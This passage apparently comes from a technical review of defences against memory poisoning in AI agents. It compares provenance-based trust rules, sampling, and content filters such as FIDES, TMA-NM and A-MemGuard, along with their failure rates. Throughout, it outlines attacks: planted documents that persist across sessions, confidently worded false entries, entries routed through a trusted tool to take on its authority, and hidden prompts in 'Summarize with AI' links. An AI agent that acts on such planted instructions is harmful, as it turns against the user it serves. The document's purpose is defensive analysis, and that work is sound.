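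The judge is another weak point. Each test scenario had a known correct answer and a known false one, but a judge that doesn't know a company's real expense limit can't reliably tell whether an answer states it correctly. An attacker might also write answers to mislead the judge.

The second component lowered usefulness on harmless questions from 90% to 85%. The test used 80 such questions across four versions of the defence, so if they were divided equally, the drop amounts to one question. The increase in computation is clearer, from one model call per question to ten.

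Usefulness could fall much further when only one memory holds the answer, because sampling is as likely to leave out a lone true entry as a lone false one. With 20 candidates, the true entry would appear in most of the samples only about 10% of the time.

### Why a minimum resists confident wording

A system can also use an entry's origin to decide how strongly to believe it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* uses the rule

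trust = min(provenance score, content score).

The content score depends on how confident an entry sounds. False entries written in an authoritative style scored 0.96 on average, while hesitant ones scored 0.25. These entries were written for the paper to test the scorer, so the results show that an attacker can manipulate it, but not how often real attackers would.

Suppose entries from web pages have a provenance score of 0.2, and a confident false entry from one of them scores 0.96 for its wording. The entry would get 0.58 if the system averaged the two scores and 0.2 if it took the minimum. An average, or any other weighted sum, lets the attacker make up for a doubtful source by writing better. Taking the minimum prevents this, because wording can then lower trust but never raise it above the source's score.

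In a simulation, the system received four trusted statements of the true value, then up to 50 false ones from a source with a score of 0.2. A majority count gave the false answer after ten false statements, and a system that trusted content gave it after one. The minimum rule still gave the true answer after 50.

The rule resists repetition because of how the system updates its beliefs. If there are two possible values and an entry has trust r, each statement multiplies the odds of the value it supports by

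r / (1 − r).

With r = 0.2, each repetition of a false claim multiplies its odds by 0.25, so the system believes it less. At 0.5 repetition has no effect, and at 0.6 each repetition multiplies the odds by 1.5, so enough repetitions will make the system believe the claim. This fits the paper's finding that the protection holds up to a source score of 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. By the same reasoning, if there are three possible values, the score at which repetition has no effect falls to one third.

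True statements from doubtful sources are discounted in the same way. When genuine corrections came from a source with a score of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

When a memory summarises several sources, Xu and colleagues give each claim in it no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it, so adding a user's words to a web page's claim doesn't give the claim more authority. When the labels were accurate, this rule blocked all unauthorised high-risk actions in their tests and still allowed actions that the user had confirmed.

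### When the record of origin is missing or wrong

A memory's trust label has to last as long as the memory. Ahad and colleagues tested FIDES, a published defence that tracks how far an agent can trust its data within a session. When an agent retrieved a planted document in a later session, the label had disappeared in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. FIDES was not designed to protect memory across sessions, so this result doesn't show that it fails at its intended task.

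Ahad and colleagues' own defence stores the label in the memory database alongside the document. At retrieval, it searches outside documents for instructions about which data to include and removes any it finds. It blocked the attack in 107 of the 110 cases. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's summary of an outside document may enter the store as internal content, and that an attacker may reword the instructions so that the search misses them.

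The minimum rule also fails when an entry's origin is disguised. When false entries passed through a trusted tool and took on its high score, attack success returned to 100%. Tracking the content back to its original source reduced the rate to 0% in the simulation, but *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* leaves the tracking itself to future work.

A correct label doesn't help if the trusted source is compromised. When Louck had one trusted source confirm the attacker's value, TMA-NM still blocked every attack, but with two independent compromised sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. When two sources shared underlying data, 67% also succeeded if the monitor counted the sources separately, but none did if it counted them as one. Someone therefore has to know which sources depend on each other, just as the designer of a stack of partial passes has to know which passes fail together.

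Some attacks, such as the prompts behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, arrive through the user's own channel. A system that labels entries by channel could attribute the planted instruction to the user and give it the highest authority, unless it can distinguish text the user typed from text a link supplied. A user can also tell an assistant something false by mistake.

Strict rules about origin also make useful outside information harder to use. In Aegis, using provenance as a ranking weight removed evidence the agent needed. TMA-NM is less drastic because it prompts the user to confirm an action when two trusted sources aren't available. But Louck doesn't know how often two such sources exist for everyday tasks, and users who see many requests may start approving them without reading them. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that trick the user into confirming.

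### What content passes add behind an origin check

Content passes can also block useful information. In Ahad and colleagues' test, A-MemGuard blocked 8 of 10 legitimate regulatory documents and detected 7 of 14 poisoned ones. They attribute this to validators tuned to openly hostile wording, but the version that Wei and colleagues published uses a consensus check, so the result may partly reflect how Ahad and colleagues adapted it. The samples are also too small to show that A-MemGuard generally blocks legitimate documents more often than poisoned ones. Still, an organisation couldn't safely let such a pass delete documents on its verdict alone.

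A content pass is easier to justify where a record of origin gives no protection. TMA-NM lets planted entries influence answers, so an agent that mainly answers questions still needs a check that compares new entries with its existing knowledge. This check can also catch false entries from trusted writers, which would otherwise carry full authority because of their labels. SMSR's sampling is useful for the same reason, although it compares answers rather than entries.

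Content passes can also reduce how many questions users have to answer. If a filter removes an obvious attack from an email, the agent never proposes the payment and the monitor doesn't need to prompt the user about it. Louck recommends using filters this way, as an imperfect first step before TMA-NM.

In this arrangement, a content pass should be able to lower an entry's authority but never raise it. If the pass misses a planted entry, that entry then has only the authority of its source. A false positive can still deprive the agent of a useful memory, so sending a doubtful entry for review is usually better than deleting it.

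Once an origin check is in place, a content pass is useful only if it catches attacks that the check lets through, such as false entries from trusted writers and entries that change only an answer. An ablation that uses only unsigned entries would make every content pass behind SMSR's signatures look useless, because the signature check would reject those entries first.
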